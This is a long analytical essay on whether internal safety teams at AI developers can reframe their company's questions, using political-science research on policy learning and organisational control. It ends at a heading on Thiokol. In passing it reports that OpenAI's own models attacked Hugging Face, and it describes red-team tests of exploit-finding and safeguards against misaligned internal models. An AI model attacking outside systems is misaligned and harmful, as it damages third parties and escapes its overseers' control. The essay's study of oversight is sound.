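# Internal safety teams at AI developers: can they change the question, and to whom do they answer?

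## What do internal safety teams do, and how does reframing a question differ from answering it?

An internal safety team is a group of employees at an AI developer whose job is to find, measure or reduce the dangers of the company's models, or to advise on how the company should govern them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time), employ such staff, as do many older technology companies. The company that builds the model hires these employees, pays them and decides what they may see, which distinguishes them from government testers and outside auditors.

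Team names and boundaries shift often. The work underneath is steadier and falls into roughly five kinds.

### The main kinds of team

Alignment researchers study whether a model pursues what its developers intend, and how to train it to do so. Anthropic's *Research*, the company's list of its research groups, includes an Alignment team that works on understanding the risks of AI models and keeping future ones helpful and honest, and an Interpretability team that tries to work out how language models function internally. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Misalignment Research* describes a team that is supposed to identify and measure such risks long before they can do damage. One of its four lines of work is building realistic demonstrations of how a system could go wrong. Alignment researchers usually produce papers, demonstrations and training methods, which are used mainly by other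 researchers and the staff who train the next model. Some of this work is closely tied to the product. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* describes a team that builds training data for AI agents (models that carry out tasks of many steps on their own) and turns failures in real use into material for further training.

Dangerous-capability testers focus more narrowly on whether a model could cause mass harm, either by itself or by helping someone. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a project in which the team had Anthropic's model, Claude, search the Firefox browser's code for vulnerabilities, and later tested whether it could work out on its own how to exploit them. OpenAI's counterpart is its Preparedness team. Another advertisement, OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*,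 divides the team's work into measuring capabilities, keeping safeguards on schedule, and setting targets for those safeguards by maintaining the company's written rules on severe risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) records both a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026 and the company's denial. Testers write reports for the executives who decide on a launch. The public gets a shorter account in the "system card" that a developer releases with a new model.

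Safeguards staff build the defences that operate while customers use a model. These include training the model to refuse certain requests, automatic monitoring for misuse, human review of flagged accounts, bans and identity checks. At OpenAI, an organisation called Safety Systems handles much of this. One of its current tasks, according to OpenAI's *Researcher, Safety & Privacy*, is detecting harmful use without exposing users' data. Safeguards staff produce working software that product teams need before they can ship.

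Responsibility and ethics teams are an older type that spread through the industry before chatbots did. Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023) reports that they usually help product teams deal with problems in training data, correct models that treat groups unfairly, and judge whether a model is explainable enough for its intended use. Google's responsibility team has about 90 people, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Anthropic's nearest equivalent, Societal Impacts, is more of a research group and studies how people use AI.

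Governance and policy staff draft the company's internal rules, advise its leadership and deal with governments. A typical product is OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), published in May, which explains how the company's practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* describes policy work as telling policymakers and civil society what the company sees at the frontier. Anthropic's stated priorities for its Public Policy team include model safety and transparency, but also export controls, infrastructure investment and protections for people who pay electricity bills. The company has an ordinary commercial interest in several of these, so only part of such a department counts as a safety team.

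A single unit can also combine these kinds. In March 2026 Anthropic put the Frontier Red Team, Societal Impacts and its economists into one unit, the Anthropic Institute, under co-founder Jack Clark. Anthropic tasks the unit with reporting to the outside world on what the company is learning and with informing how the company acts.

### Answering a question and reframing it

These teams mostly answer questions. Answering a question here means supplying findings on a matter that management has already defined, using criteria already set. Reframing a question means changing what the company is deciding, the criteria it uses, or who must prove what to whom.

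Biological risk is a convenient example because OpenAI has published its procedure in detail. The version described below comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which may since have changed. In August, a month after OpenAI's own models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework.

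Suppose management asks whether a model crosses the company's threshold for biological risk. The OpenAI document sets two levels. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with basic relevant training, real help towards making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could provide. It reaches "Critical" if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a threat without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment. Testers run automated evaluations that cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release. They report the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders. The panel can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or call for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or consultation with outside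 experts. If the answer is "High", the company must have adequate safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. Answering the question can therefore delay a lucrative launch, even though the testers have not changed the criteria.

A tester might instead ask whether the threshold is right and whether it should also cover use inside the company. These questions challenge the criteria themselves. If a new model were compared with today's tools instead of those available in 2021, its effect would look smaller, because novices can get more help elsewhere as capable AI tools spread. The same test results could then fall on the other side of the threshold. The question about internal use arises because, at the High level for biology, OpenAI ties its safeguards against misuse to external release and requires only security controls during development. At the High level for cybersecurity,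 it also requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale use within the company. Somebody could reasonably ask why biology lacks that rule. One possible reply is that the company has few employees and knows them, unlike its customers. An objector could say that this addresses careless or malicious users but not a model that acts on its own. Evaluation scores can't settle this disagreement, because it is about which situations the scores should govern.

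OpenAI has since widened its published frame on this point. The headings of its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treat research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with their own protections. An even larger change concerns the burden of proof. Under a threshold system, the main duties begin once someone has evidence that a model is dangerous enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Under that rule, a run could no longer continue just because testers had reported no danger. OpenAI calls the full version, a structured argument of the kind used in aviation, an aspiration for now.

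The third question, "Should this model be trained at all, and is that ours to decide?", goes beyond criteria. The 2025 framework touches on it at one point. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, and the company itself judges whether it has met that condition. A test report can inform the answer to the third question but cannot settle it, because the answer depends on which benefits justify the risk and on who may accept a risk on behalf of people outside the company.

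By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future models inside the laboratory or stop training more advanced ones, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios. Neither company had announced such a decision for its next generation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, then proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that OpenAI thinks society should decide how far apart human and artificial intelligence should be, and that the proposal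 did not specify how to enforce the limits or what role governments would play. This is reframing on a large scale, but it is weak evidence about safety teams, because Altman and Brockman can redefine the company's questions by virtue of running it. The proposal does not show whether a researcher several levels below them could have done the same.

Answering a question and reframing it are hard to separate in practice, because whoever designs a test partly decides what the threshold means. A phrase like "real help to a novice" has no definite meaning until someone picks the tasks, the novices and the passing score. The job description of OpenAI's Preparedness staff also includes maintaining the framework, so proposing new criteria is formally part of their work, although the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and the leadership decides on them.

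The other complication is that reframing need not mean more caution. In the 2025 revision OpenAI limited its tracked risks to those that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion, which had been one of the tracked categories, failed these criteria and dropped out, leaving other company policies to deal with it. That changed which questions the framework's testers had to answer, and it did so by taking one away. (Political scientists sort changes of this sort by depth, as in Peter Hall's three orders of policy change, which run from new settings through new tools to new goals.)

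### The company as a bureaucracy

Much of the scholarship on experts inside organisations comes from the study of governments, so it matters how far an AI company resembles a government. The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of bureaucracy in *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920. A bureaucracy in his sense divides its work into offices with fixed duties and ranks them so that each answers to the one above. It works from written files and general rules, and fills its posts with trained, salaried experts. Weber applied the concept to private firms as well as states, and thought the very large companies of his day were among the strictest examples.

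A frontier developer's safety work has most of these features. The teams have written remits. OpenAI told Constantin that the researchers who lead its work on cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all report to a head of safety. The Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report are files in Weber's sense, and the framework is the general rule. OpenAI also looks for trained experts, with a doctorate or other degree in a relevant field, at least two years in AI safety and at least four in research engineering.

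The fit is imperfect. Stanford HAI cites earlier research that found technology businesses were informal and nonhierarchical and tended to put rapid product innovation above everything else. A written procedure also shows only how a company intends to decide, and the company may decide differently in the week before a launch.

In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber held that a good official may protest against an order but must then carry it out as if he agreed with it. This is close to a definition of answering a question rather than reframing it. But in *Economy and Society* he observed that a politician is an amateur among trained officials and depends on them for his picture of the problem, which would seem to give them some room to reframe it. Weber made an exception for the capitalist entrepreneur, whom he thought the only figure able to match the bureaucracy's knowledge within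 his own business. If he was right, safety staff have a smaller knowledge advantage over a technically expert founder than civil servants have over a minister.

### Where a company differs from a ministry

The most obvious difference is that a company has owners, whereas a ministry is led by a minister whose government voters can remove. In the OpenAI framework, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on a launch. That person also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and may decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A committee of the board oversees this process, and the board can reverse a decision. None of these people is elected by the public, and the safety staff have no public mandate, meaning authority to act for the public that comes from law or from elected officials. The Californian and European rules mentioned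 above put duties on the company, but they do not make its researchers public officers.

Developers also face competition. Unlike a ministry that takes an extra six months over a licence, a developer that delays can lose customers, staff and investors to rivals, and this pressure affects the safety criteria themselves. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its required safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them. To do so, it must judge that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, admit the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. A decision at another company can therefore reopen a question that OpenAI's own staff had settled. Competition also affects pauses. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026. By its own account in InfoCom, this put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it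 did not know whether other laboratories applied similar standards.

Weber's typical official had a secure post, often for life, and Weber thought protection against arbitrary dismissal helped officials do their duty without regard to personal considerations. Staff at a frontier developer work on nearly the opposite terms. OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness*, the advertisement for the team's top job, offers employment at will, so either side can end it at any time, and lets the company change the pay based on its own results or market conditions. The mitigation researcher's post pays $295,000 to $445,000 plus equity, which gives the person who may have to recommend a delay a personal stake in the company's value. But such people can also leave easily. Among the founding hires that Anthropic named for its Institute, one had previously worked at OpenAI and another at Google DeepMind. Equity may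 make staff slower to raise an awkward question, while good prospects elsewhere may make them bolder, and we can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

This leaves open whether safety staff can reframe what their company is deciding or can only answer the questions management gives them. It also leaves open whether their lack of a public mandate only weakens their position when they raise a larger question, or also casts doubt on whether that question is theirs to settle.

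## What do studies of policy learning say about who changes the question?

Political scientists have argued since the 1970s about whether civil servants only carry out what politicians want or also shape which goals politicians consider. Much of this argument is in research on policy learning, which is policy change that comes from new knowledge or experience and not only from a shift in power. The classic studies are about governments, where salaried experts, like a safety team, worked under people who could overrule them.

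### Officials who puzzled over pensions

Hugh Heclo's *Modern Social Politics in Britain and Sweden* (1974) is a history of unemployment insurance and old-age pensions in the two countries. The standard explanation of such policies was that governments acted under pressure from parties, voters and organised interests. Heclo accepted that this happens and called it "powering", but argued that governments also "puzzle", because the people in office often don't know what to do, or even who wants what. He described policymaking as "a form of collective puzzlement on society's behalf".

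The sociologist Theda Skocpol summarises his findings in *Bringing the State Back In* (1985). In both countries, civil servants consistently contributed more to social policy than parties or interest groups did. Parties and interest groups made demands sporadically, in response to crises, while officials were there all the time. Officials had records of the existing schemes, and they framed new proposals mainly as repairs to what they thought had gone wrong with the previous policy. They had more influence in Sweden than in Britain. Sweden had a centralised bureaucracy before it industrialised or became fully democratic, so its officials could take the initiative from the start.

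Heclo gave a special role to "policy middlemen", people who worked where several groups met and had access to information, ideas and positions that ordinary members of an organisation lacked. Bennett and Howlett (1992), in *The lessons of learning*, quote his view that these people mattered because they were sensitive to the changes around them and had access to powerful institutions, rather than because they had any special gift for abstract thought.

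William Beveridge fits the description. He had worked at a settlement house in the East End of London and written for a newspaper before he joined the Board of Trade in 1908, where he helped to design the unemployment insurance that Parliament enacted in 1911. He was a serving official when he reframed the problem of unemployment in the full sense. Under the poor law, it had largely been attributed to the character of the unemployed. In his 1909 book on unemployment, subtitled *A Problem of Industry*, Beveridge attributed it to the way the labour market was organised.

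Scholars disagree about what Heclo's evidence means. Skocpol reads the book as proof that a state's own officials can set the direction of policy. Bennett and Howlett draw almost the opposite conclusion, that society drives the learning and the middlemen pass the changes on to government. They also complain that Heclo never settled what makes someone a middleman, and that most of his examples were prominent members of government or officials with few links to any interest group. This matters for safety teams because each reading implies a different source of influence. If officials owed their influence to their records and their permanence, a safety team gains most by staying in place and accumulating knowledge. If they owed it to their contacts, the team needs to talk to people outside the company, which management can restrict.

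### Hall's three orders of change

Heclo showed that officials matter, but not in which decisions they matter most. Hall (1993) examined this for British economic policy between 1970 and 1989 in *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State*. He chose a case where officials were likely to have influence, because the subject was highly technical and the British civil service was unusually hierarchical and closed. If experts could not control the direction of policy there, they would be unlikely to control it elsewhere.

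Hall divided policy into goals, the tools for reaching them and the settings of those tools. For example, a government's goal might be to relieve poverty among the old, its tool a state pension, and the setting the level of benefit. A first-order change alters only the settings. A second-order change introduces new tools for the same goal. A third-order change alters the goals or their ranking, along with the tools and settings.

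British governments changed settings at every budget, and often more than once a year. Treasury officials dominated the process because they controlled the advice the chancellor received and the forecasts behind it. A determined prime minister could push policy in one direction, as Edward Heath did for all-out growth in 1972, but no politician had the expertise to manage the economy without the officials. Business and union groups argued their case before each budget, but the Treasury mostly discounted it.

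Officials also led the introduction of new tools. In 1971 the Bank of England replaced limits on bank lending with Competition and Credit Control, which relied mainly on interest rates. The Bank's officials had begun the underlying studies before Heath took office. The Treasury lacked the expertise to examine the scheme properly, gave it a cursory review, and promoted it to ministers as a way to encourage competition among banks. The scheme went badly, with a broad measure of the money supply rising by 60 percent in 1972–73, and the government brought back quantitative controls.

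A later reform, cash limits, worked better. The Treasury had planned public spending by volume, and in 1974–75 spending apparently rose by £4.9 billion more than published plans and announced changes could explain. Before Labour came to office, officials had devised an alternative that gave each department a fixed sum in pounds. They presented it when the chancellor had a problem it would solve. Then in the early 1980s officials at the Bank and the Treasury persuaded Margaret Thatcher's government to give up strict targets for the money supply. The officials had to operate these targets and considered them unworkable. Thatcher's resistance delayed the change, but by 1985 the central targets were largely notional.

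In all of these cases, dissatisfaction with an existing tool triggered the change. The people who operate a tool are usually the first to notice that it doesn't work, and they are well placed to have a replacement ready.

By contrast, officials did not lead Britain's move from Keynesian to monetarist policy. By Hall's account, the vast majority of government economists were nearly as Keynesian in 1979 as they had been in 1970. Keynesian governments had treated the private economy as unstable and used taxes and public spending to hold down unemployment. Monetarists thought the private economy was stable, blamed inflation mainly on the money supply, and denied that managing demand could push unemployment below a "natural" rate for long. With the move to monetarism, inflation replaced unemployment as the main concern.

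To explain the difference, Hall borrowed from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, and proposed that officials work within a policy paradigm, a framework of ideas about what the problem is, which goals are attainable and which tools can attain them. Officials take most of it for granted because it is built into the language they use to discuss their work. Each paradigm has its own account of how the world works, so supporters of rival paradigms often cannot agree on what data would decide between them. Somebody then has to judge whose expertise counts. In Britain, economists could not make that judgement for the government on technical grounds, and reaching it took most of a decade.

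Policy failures came first. Inflation and unemployment rose together, which Keynesian analysis could neither fully anticipate nor explain, and officials misjudged policy as a result. In March 1974, for example, the Treasury endorsed higher taxes on companies, then had to offset them with emergency relief that autumn. Governments tried to rescue the old approach with incomes policies, negotiated limits on pay. These required years of bargaining with the unions and undermined one of the chief attractions of Keynesian policy, that it could steer the economy without interfering in individual firms.

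Meanwhile the Treasury was losing its monopoly on authority. Distrustful members of Parliament forced the government to release details of its secret economic model, and new research institutes and financial firms joined the debate. Influential journalists such as Samuel Brittan took up monetarism even though most British economists still rejected it. Thatcher adopted it too, partly to fix the economy and partly to use against the leaders of her own party and then against Labour. After she won the 1979 election, she filled the important cabinet committees with supporters, appointed an outside monetarist as the Treasury's chief economic adviser and promoted sympathetic civil servants. The Treasury's routines had changed decisively by 1982.

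### Influence that builds up slowly

Hall's history suggests that goals change through a political event at an identifiable time. Carol Weiss, an American scholar who studied how governments use research, described a slower process. In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), she argued that officials seldom act directly on a study's finding. More often, ideas from many studies reach them through colleagues, conferences and newspapers, until they see a problem differently and can no longer say which study changed their minds. In this process, which Weiss called the enlightenment model, research that contradicts what decision makers currently want can still have an effect, because people have time to get used to it.

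Safety staff who only answer assigned questions might still change which questions their managers think of asking a few years later, by supplying distinctions that the managers come to use. The same process may also explain how ideas become available before a crisis. Monetarism, for example, was a developed theory with substantial support among American economists well before British politicians had a use for it.

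There are two reasons to be careful with this idea. First, Weiss pointed out that nothing in the process filters out bad research, so oversimplified or mistaken findings can spread as easily as sound ones. She also described officials citing research to support a position they already hold, or commissioning it to put off a decision. Second, gradual influence can't be traced to a particular decision, so a team with a great deal of influence and a team with none can look the same for years.

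### Four settings for learning

Whether experts can teach decision makers anything also depends on the kind of problem and on whom others recognise as authorities on it. In *When Policy Learning meets Policy Styles*, Dunlop and Radaelli (2021) combine these two conditions, which they call tractability and certification, to get four modes of learning. A problem is tractable when uncertainty is low enough for decision makers to compare the results of different choices.

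| | Some actors are recognised authorities | Actors have roughly equal standing |
|---|---|---|
| **High uncertainty** | Epistemic learning: experts teach decision makers | Reflexive learning: participants explore values and solutions through open discussion |
| **Low uncertainty** | Hierarchical learning: authorities and established rules direct what people learn | Bargaining: parties learn one another's preferences as they negotiate |

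The campaign against the chemicals that damage the ozone layer is a standard case of epistemic learning. Scientists used international organisations to teach governments what would happen if they did nothing, and governments acted. Climate scientists have had much more trouble getting their proposals adopted, so expertise is evidently not enough when governments aren't ready to learn. Epistemic learning can also shut other people out. Baekkeskov and Öberg compared the responses of Sweden and Denmark to the 2009 influenza pandemic and found that expert advice helped build consensus by freezing wider debate.

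Genetically modified food provides one successful and one unsuccessful example of reflexive learning. From the mid-1980s the European Commission and Parliament brought citizens, environmentalists and animal welfare experts into inquiries, working groups and conferences. Dunlop and Radaelli credit these participants' input with an effective moratorium on growing genetically modified crops in the European Union. The British government later held a national debate, GM Nation. Its evaluators found that it had badly drafted objectives, failed to engage a wide range of citizens and left unclear how the government would use the results.

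Testing a model for biological risk looks like epistemic learning, because uncertainty is high and the company treats its testers as the experts. Success can shift the mode toward hierarchy. Once the testers have set a threshold and written a protocol, the problem looks more tractable, and later testers may find that their job is to apply the rules built on their predecessors' expertise.

Nobody has recognised expertise in which risks other people ought to accept, so on this scheme the question of whether a company should train a model at all calls for reflexive learning among a much wider group. In *Learning in Political Analysis*, Vagionaki and Trein place the deep changes of ideas that interested Hall in the reflexive mode, and learning about particular policy tools in the epistemic one. A company that refers a question about acceptable risk to its safety team alone treats a disagreement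 about values as a technical problem.

Dunlop and Radaelli's examples of actors with high certification, or standing, include independent central banks and elected politicians, whose standing comes from law or votes. A safety team's standing inside the company depends mostly on management's willingness to grant it. Individual researchers may also have a scientific reputation that management can't take away, though management can decline to consult them.

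### Predictions for a safety team

These studies suggest that a safety team will have a lot of influence over settings, because it runs the tests and writes the reports, much as the Treasury produced the forecasts. It should also be able to invent tools, particularly when an existing tool has visibly failed and the team has a substitute ready. It should have little influence over goals unless failures discredit the company's current approach and people outside the company take up an alternative.

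The three questions about biological risk in the worked example fall at different points on Hall's scale. Answering "Does this model cross the company's threshold?" requires no policy change, because testers apply existing settings.

The question "Is the threshold right, and should it also cover use inside the company?" mixes two orders of change. Changing the baseline from the tools of 2021 to today's tools would alter a setting, which is a first-order change. Extending the rule to internal use would be a second-order change if the company had to introduce new controls for it. A duty to document safety before training continues would also be second-order, because it adds a new policy tool, as long as the company's goals stayed the same.

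"Should this model be trained at all, and is that ours to decide?" is a third-order question, because answering it means weighing the goal of building more capable models against other goals. The second half of the question is about authority, which in Britain was already moving away from the Treasury several years before the country's goals changed. If companies follow the same pattern, arguments about who should oversee a developer are likely to become serious before the developer gives up a major goal.

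In Hall's comparison, Heath and Thatcher both came to power promising lower inflation and a smaller role for the state, and both met rising unemployment and heavy pressure to change course. Heath reversed his policy, while Thatcher held on, partly because monetarism gave her a worked-out argument for refusing. Safety staff who want to change a company's goals would therefore also need, as well as objections to the present course, an account of what the company should do instead that managers could defend under commercial pressure.

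A change of goals could also be imposed on a safety team. The Treasury economists of the 1970s defended the old paradigm, and Thatcher worked around them and then changed who got promoted. A new chief executive with different priorities could do the same to researchers who had spent years building safety criteria.

A company has no general election to settle a contest of ideas, but Hall also stressed the role of the press, the financial markets and the outside institutes that sprang up once the Treasury's model was available. All of these have counterparts around an AI developer, though they may not favour what safety staff want. Britain's creditors favoured monetarism, and a developer's investors may prefer an earlier launch.

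### How well the theory holds up

Heclo's evidence fits poorly with the prediction that experts have little influence over policy goals. Beveridge and his colleagues helped change what the government thought unemployment was, as well as adjusting benefit levels. The two studies may differ because one field was more settled than the other. Postwar British economic policy had an elaborate doctrine, set out in Treasury manuals and textbooks, while officials working on early social insurance had much less to overturn. Hall allowed for this, noting that in some fields the ideas behind policy are more loosely connected and change more often.

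AI safety is a young field, so its staff may have some of the freedom Beveridge had. Whoever writes a company's first definition of a dangerous capability sets the terms of later arguments. The commitment to build more capable models is much less open to change, since the company's revenue and investment depend on it. Staff are therefore more likely to reframe how the company manages risk than whether it takes the risk on.

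A second challenge is to the single dramatic break in Hall's history. Pemberton and Oliver, in *Learning and change in 20th-century British economic policy* (2004), applied his concepts to a longer period, starting in the 1930s. They found that a paradigm can fail without being replaced wholesale, and that a battle of ideas among administrators can matter as much as a political struggle. Keynesian ideas entered government over the 1930s and 1940s, policymakers revised them substantially in the 1960s, and the framework that replaced them after the 1970s also underwent major revisions. Carstensen and Matthijs, in *Of Paradigms and Power*, looked at British policy since 1990 and similarly argue that Hall's model can explain a jump between paradigms but misses large changes of ideas within one.

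This is better news for safety staff, who can take part in an administrative argument but can't call an election. It suggests that they should look for partial changes, repeated over several years. But winning the argument may not be enough. Hugh Pemberton's study of the 1960s, *Learning, governance and economic policy*, concludes that outsiders can reach the centre of government through networks of experts, but that competing networks can stop what people have learned from becoming policy. Managers might accept everything a safety team tells them about a risk and still change very little, because product and finance staff have their own network.

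The line between tools and goals is also less firm than Hall's scale implies. He classed cash limits as a new tool, which they officially were, but they also strengthened the Treasury against ministers who wanted to spend and made deep cuts in planned spending easier. A rule about the burden of proof could similarly change which projects an AI company approves while its stated goals stay the same. Safety staff with little say over goals may therefore have more influence than the theory suggests, unless managers foresee what the tool will do and object.

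More recent work examines who controls the learning. Hall had already remarked that puzzling and powering often go together, but many later scholars treated them as rival explanations. In a 2024 post on the blog of the journal Policy & Politics, Bishoy Zaki argues that powerful actors deliberately design and steer what others learn. They can include or exclude people, decide which evidence counts as relevant, move the work inside or outside the organisation, and reformulate the issue. A government usually has to share these powers with a parliament, courts and an opposition, whereas a company's management can use all of them on its own safety team, subject mainly to its board and the law.

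Claire Dunlop studied how the European Commission used scientific advice on a hormone that raises milk production in cows. When officials used the evidence on the hormone's safety selectively, the scientists advising them left and took their case to the British government and to specialist international bodies. The Commission then assembled scientists from other disciplines whose lessons fitted its politics better. Zaki and Dupont, who traced European climate policy from 1990 to 2022, also found that political shifts reduced scientists' access and influence. The scientists responded by changing how they described the issue, cultivating allies and pressing for changes to the advisory structures. Experts can evidently exert political pressure of their own, although these scientists had other institutions to turn to.

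Managers can control the question only so tightly. Bach (2021), in *Bureaucracies and Policy Ideas*, notes that it is hard to keep making policy cleanly separate from implementing it where officials do policy work. It is similarly hard when a tester has to decide what a vague threshold means. Managers can reject the tester's interpretation, but only if they understand it well enough to see that there was a choice.

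These predictions are hard to test on AI companies because, as Vagionaki and Trein point out, researchers have no established standard for distinguishing learning about policy tools from imitation. If a developer adopts a new safety rule, its staff may have persuaded the leadership, or the leadership may have copied a competitor. The published rule could be identical in both cases, so evidence about who proposed it, when, and against what resistance is more useful than the rule itself.

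### What Heclo's officials had that safety staff lack

The civil servants in these studies could lose an argument without losing their jobs. A Treasury official whose proposal failed under one government could keep it and offer it to the next, which is roughly how cash limits reached the chancellor. Safety staff employed at will don't have that security. If they leave, their knowledge may go with them, and so may the slow influence that Weiss described, unless colleagues have already absorbed it. But Hall expected paradigms to have the strongest hold where administrators serve for a long time, because the ideas become part of departmental routine. A team with high turnover might find it easier to drop a bad criterion, provided someone remembers why it was adopted.

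Officials also had a legal role administering schemes that legislatures had created, which gave them the records and gave other departments a reason to listen. Heclo thought puzzling was political because some people had undertaken to act for others. Safety staff may sincerely try to do the same, but their employer has asked them to puzzle on the company's behalf. If the interests of the company and the public diverge, no statute specifies which they should put first.

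Pension officials also have more time to learn from mistakes than AI safety teams do. A mistake in a pension scheme can take decades to appear, and a career official may still be there to correct it. AI developers replace their models within months or a few years, so a safety team has more chances to revise its rules but less time to find out what the last revision did. The team may apply a method that seemed adequate for one model to a much more capable one before the method's failures are clear.

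Skocpol thought that career officials were most likely to launch distinctive strategies in a crisis when they were relatively insulated from the dominant economic interests. By that standard, staff who hold equity in the company they assess are poorly insulated, even if they act with complete integrity.

Experts can also shape policy without a bureaucracy like Sweden's. Skocpol and Kenneth Finegold found that the United States Department of Agriculture was unusually capable within a fragmented national government. Its experts had planning experience and administrative capacity, and they shaped the New Deal's farm programmes beyond what powerful farm groups had demanded. But the programmes inadvertently strengthened one lobby, the American Farm Bureau Federation, which became the dominant influence on farm policy after 1936 and helped to defeat later planning efforts that threatened commercial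 farmers. A capable safety team inside a company could likewise win a change that other departments later use for their own purposes.

Skocpol was also wary of treating officials as disinterested, and suggested that whenever they act independently, they tend to reinforce their own authority. Safety staff who propose stricter tests will often also be proposing more staff, more access and more influence for themselves. They may still be right about the tests, but their independence from the company's product side does not show that they represent the public.

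## How do organisations settle which questions their experts may ask?

Managers can usually limit which questions experts ask without forbidding any. They can choose the assumptions the experts reason from, or accept the experts' conclusions without the doubts that came with them. Some issues never come up because everyone expects that raising them would achieve nothing. Scholars of organisations described all of this between the 1940s and the 1960s. Some of the best evidence comes from the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, because official inquiries questioned the people who had made the decisions.

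### Premises supplied from above

The political scientist Herbert Simon wrote in *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946) that a subordinate accepts authority whenever he lets another person's decision guide his behaviour, whatever he thinks of that decision.

Simon's book *Administrative Behavior* (1947) explains how superiors can control decisions without ordering every action, which would leave them no time for anything else. He treated a decision as a conclusion drawn from premises, so a superior who supplies the premises can largely control the conclusion someone else draws. In an introduction to the book, Simonsen distinguishes factual premises, which are claims about the organisation and its surroundings, from value premises, which include goals and moral or legal limits. One of Simon's examples is a park foreman who chooses between cutting grass, planting, maintaining roads and clearing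 up. If the city has fixed his budget and told him that safe roads come first, he still decides what to do each morning, and he knows best which roads need repair, but he can't decide that the park should have fewer roads.

A safety tester whose question management has already defined is in a similar position. Even if she is completely honest and her superiors don't interfere with her work, her finding will still fit into a decision that other people designed.

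Orders play a small part in settling which questions experts may ask. Daniel Little's *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) lists five means of influence from Simon's book: dividing up the work, creating standard practices, passing decisions downwards, providing channels of communication, and training or indoctrinating staff. Well-trained employees apply the organisation's criteria without reminders.

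According to TheorizeIt's *Administrative behavior, theory of*, people near the top of an organisation mostly decide what to do, and people near the bottom mostly decide how to do it. It also says that ends can be validated only by fiat or consensus. A tester who disagrees with a value premise therefore can't refute it by running more tests. The same limit may also explain Hall's finding that officials had much more control over the settings and tools of economic policy than over its goals.

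But subordinates also supply some of the facts on which their superiors base decisions. How much influence this gives them depends on what happens to those facts before they reach the superiors.

### Doubt lost on the way up

In *Organizations* (1958), Simon and James March called this process uncertainty absorption. It happens when someone draws inferences from evidence and passes on the inferences instead of the evidence. The recipient has little chance of checking the inferences and has to judge them by how much he trusts the sender.

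In an invented example, a developer wants to know whether its model helps novices with a laboratory procedure related to biological weapons. The developer tests 40 people, and nine of the 20 who use the model succeed, compared with six of the 20 who don't.

1. The testers report a difference of 15 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about minus 15 to plus 45. They add that the sample was small and that they had an unfinished version of the model.
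2. The head of testing, who has a dozen such results to summarise, writes that the trial found no statistically significant uplift, and mentions the small sample.
3. The launch memo tells the chief executive that the model gives novices no significant help.

Nobody has lied, but the word "significant" is now read in its ordinary sense rather than its statistical one, so a trial that could not rule out a very large effect looks like evidence of no effect. The chief executive would have to ask for the original report to find this out, and nothing in the memo gives him a reason to.

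Some summarising is unavoidable, because executives can't read every test record. March and Simon also saw that it gives influence to whoever does it. If the head of testing had written that the team could not rule out an increase of 45 points, the chief executive would have faced a different decision based on the same test of 40 people. A safety team that writes its own summary for the final decision maker therefore has more influence than one whose findings pass through a product manager.

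### Issues nobody raises

Both mechanisms so far leave a written record, either the criteria or the memo. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described a kind of control that may leave none. At the time, political scientists often measured power by studying who won recorded decisions. Bachrach and Baratz objected that this method misses "nondecision-making", in which the dominant values, accepted rules and existing power relations prevent a grievance from becoming an issue that calls for a decision. This differs from deciding to do nothing because nobody has to consider the grievance.

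They took an example from a study of Springdale, a pseudonym for a small American town. The school administrators had serious grievances but kept quiet, because they knew that rural values dominated the town, that it traditionally settled its affairs by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals. A researcher who went through the town's votes would have found no conflict over the schools.

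One objection to studying nondecisions is that nobody can observe something that didn't happen. Bachrach and Baratz replied that a researcher can observe unspoken grievances and the values and procedures that discourage people from voicing them. Geoffrey Debnam still argued in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) that the concept fails to separate covert control by particular people from a general bias that nobody directs, and that it doesn't help empirical research.

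Debnam's distinction matters in a company. If safety staff never ask whether their employer should train a model, the reason may be that a manager has let it be known that such questions damage careers. It may also be that everyone who joined the company had already accepted that it would train models. The minutes of the launch meeting would look the same in both cases, but protection against retaliation would help in the first and do very little in the second.

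### What the Thiokol engineers knew

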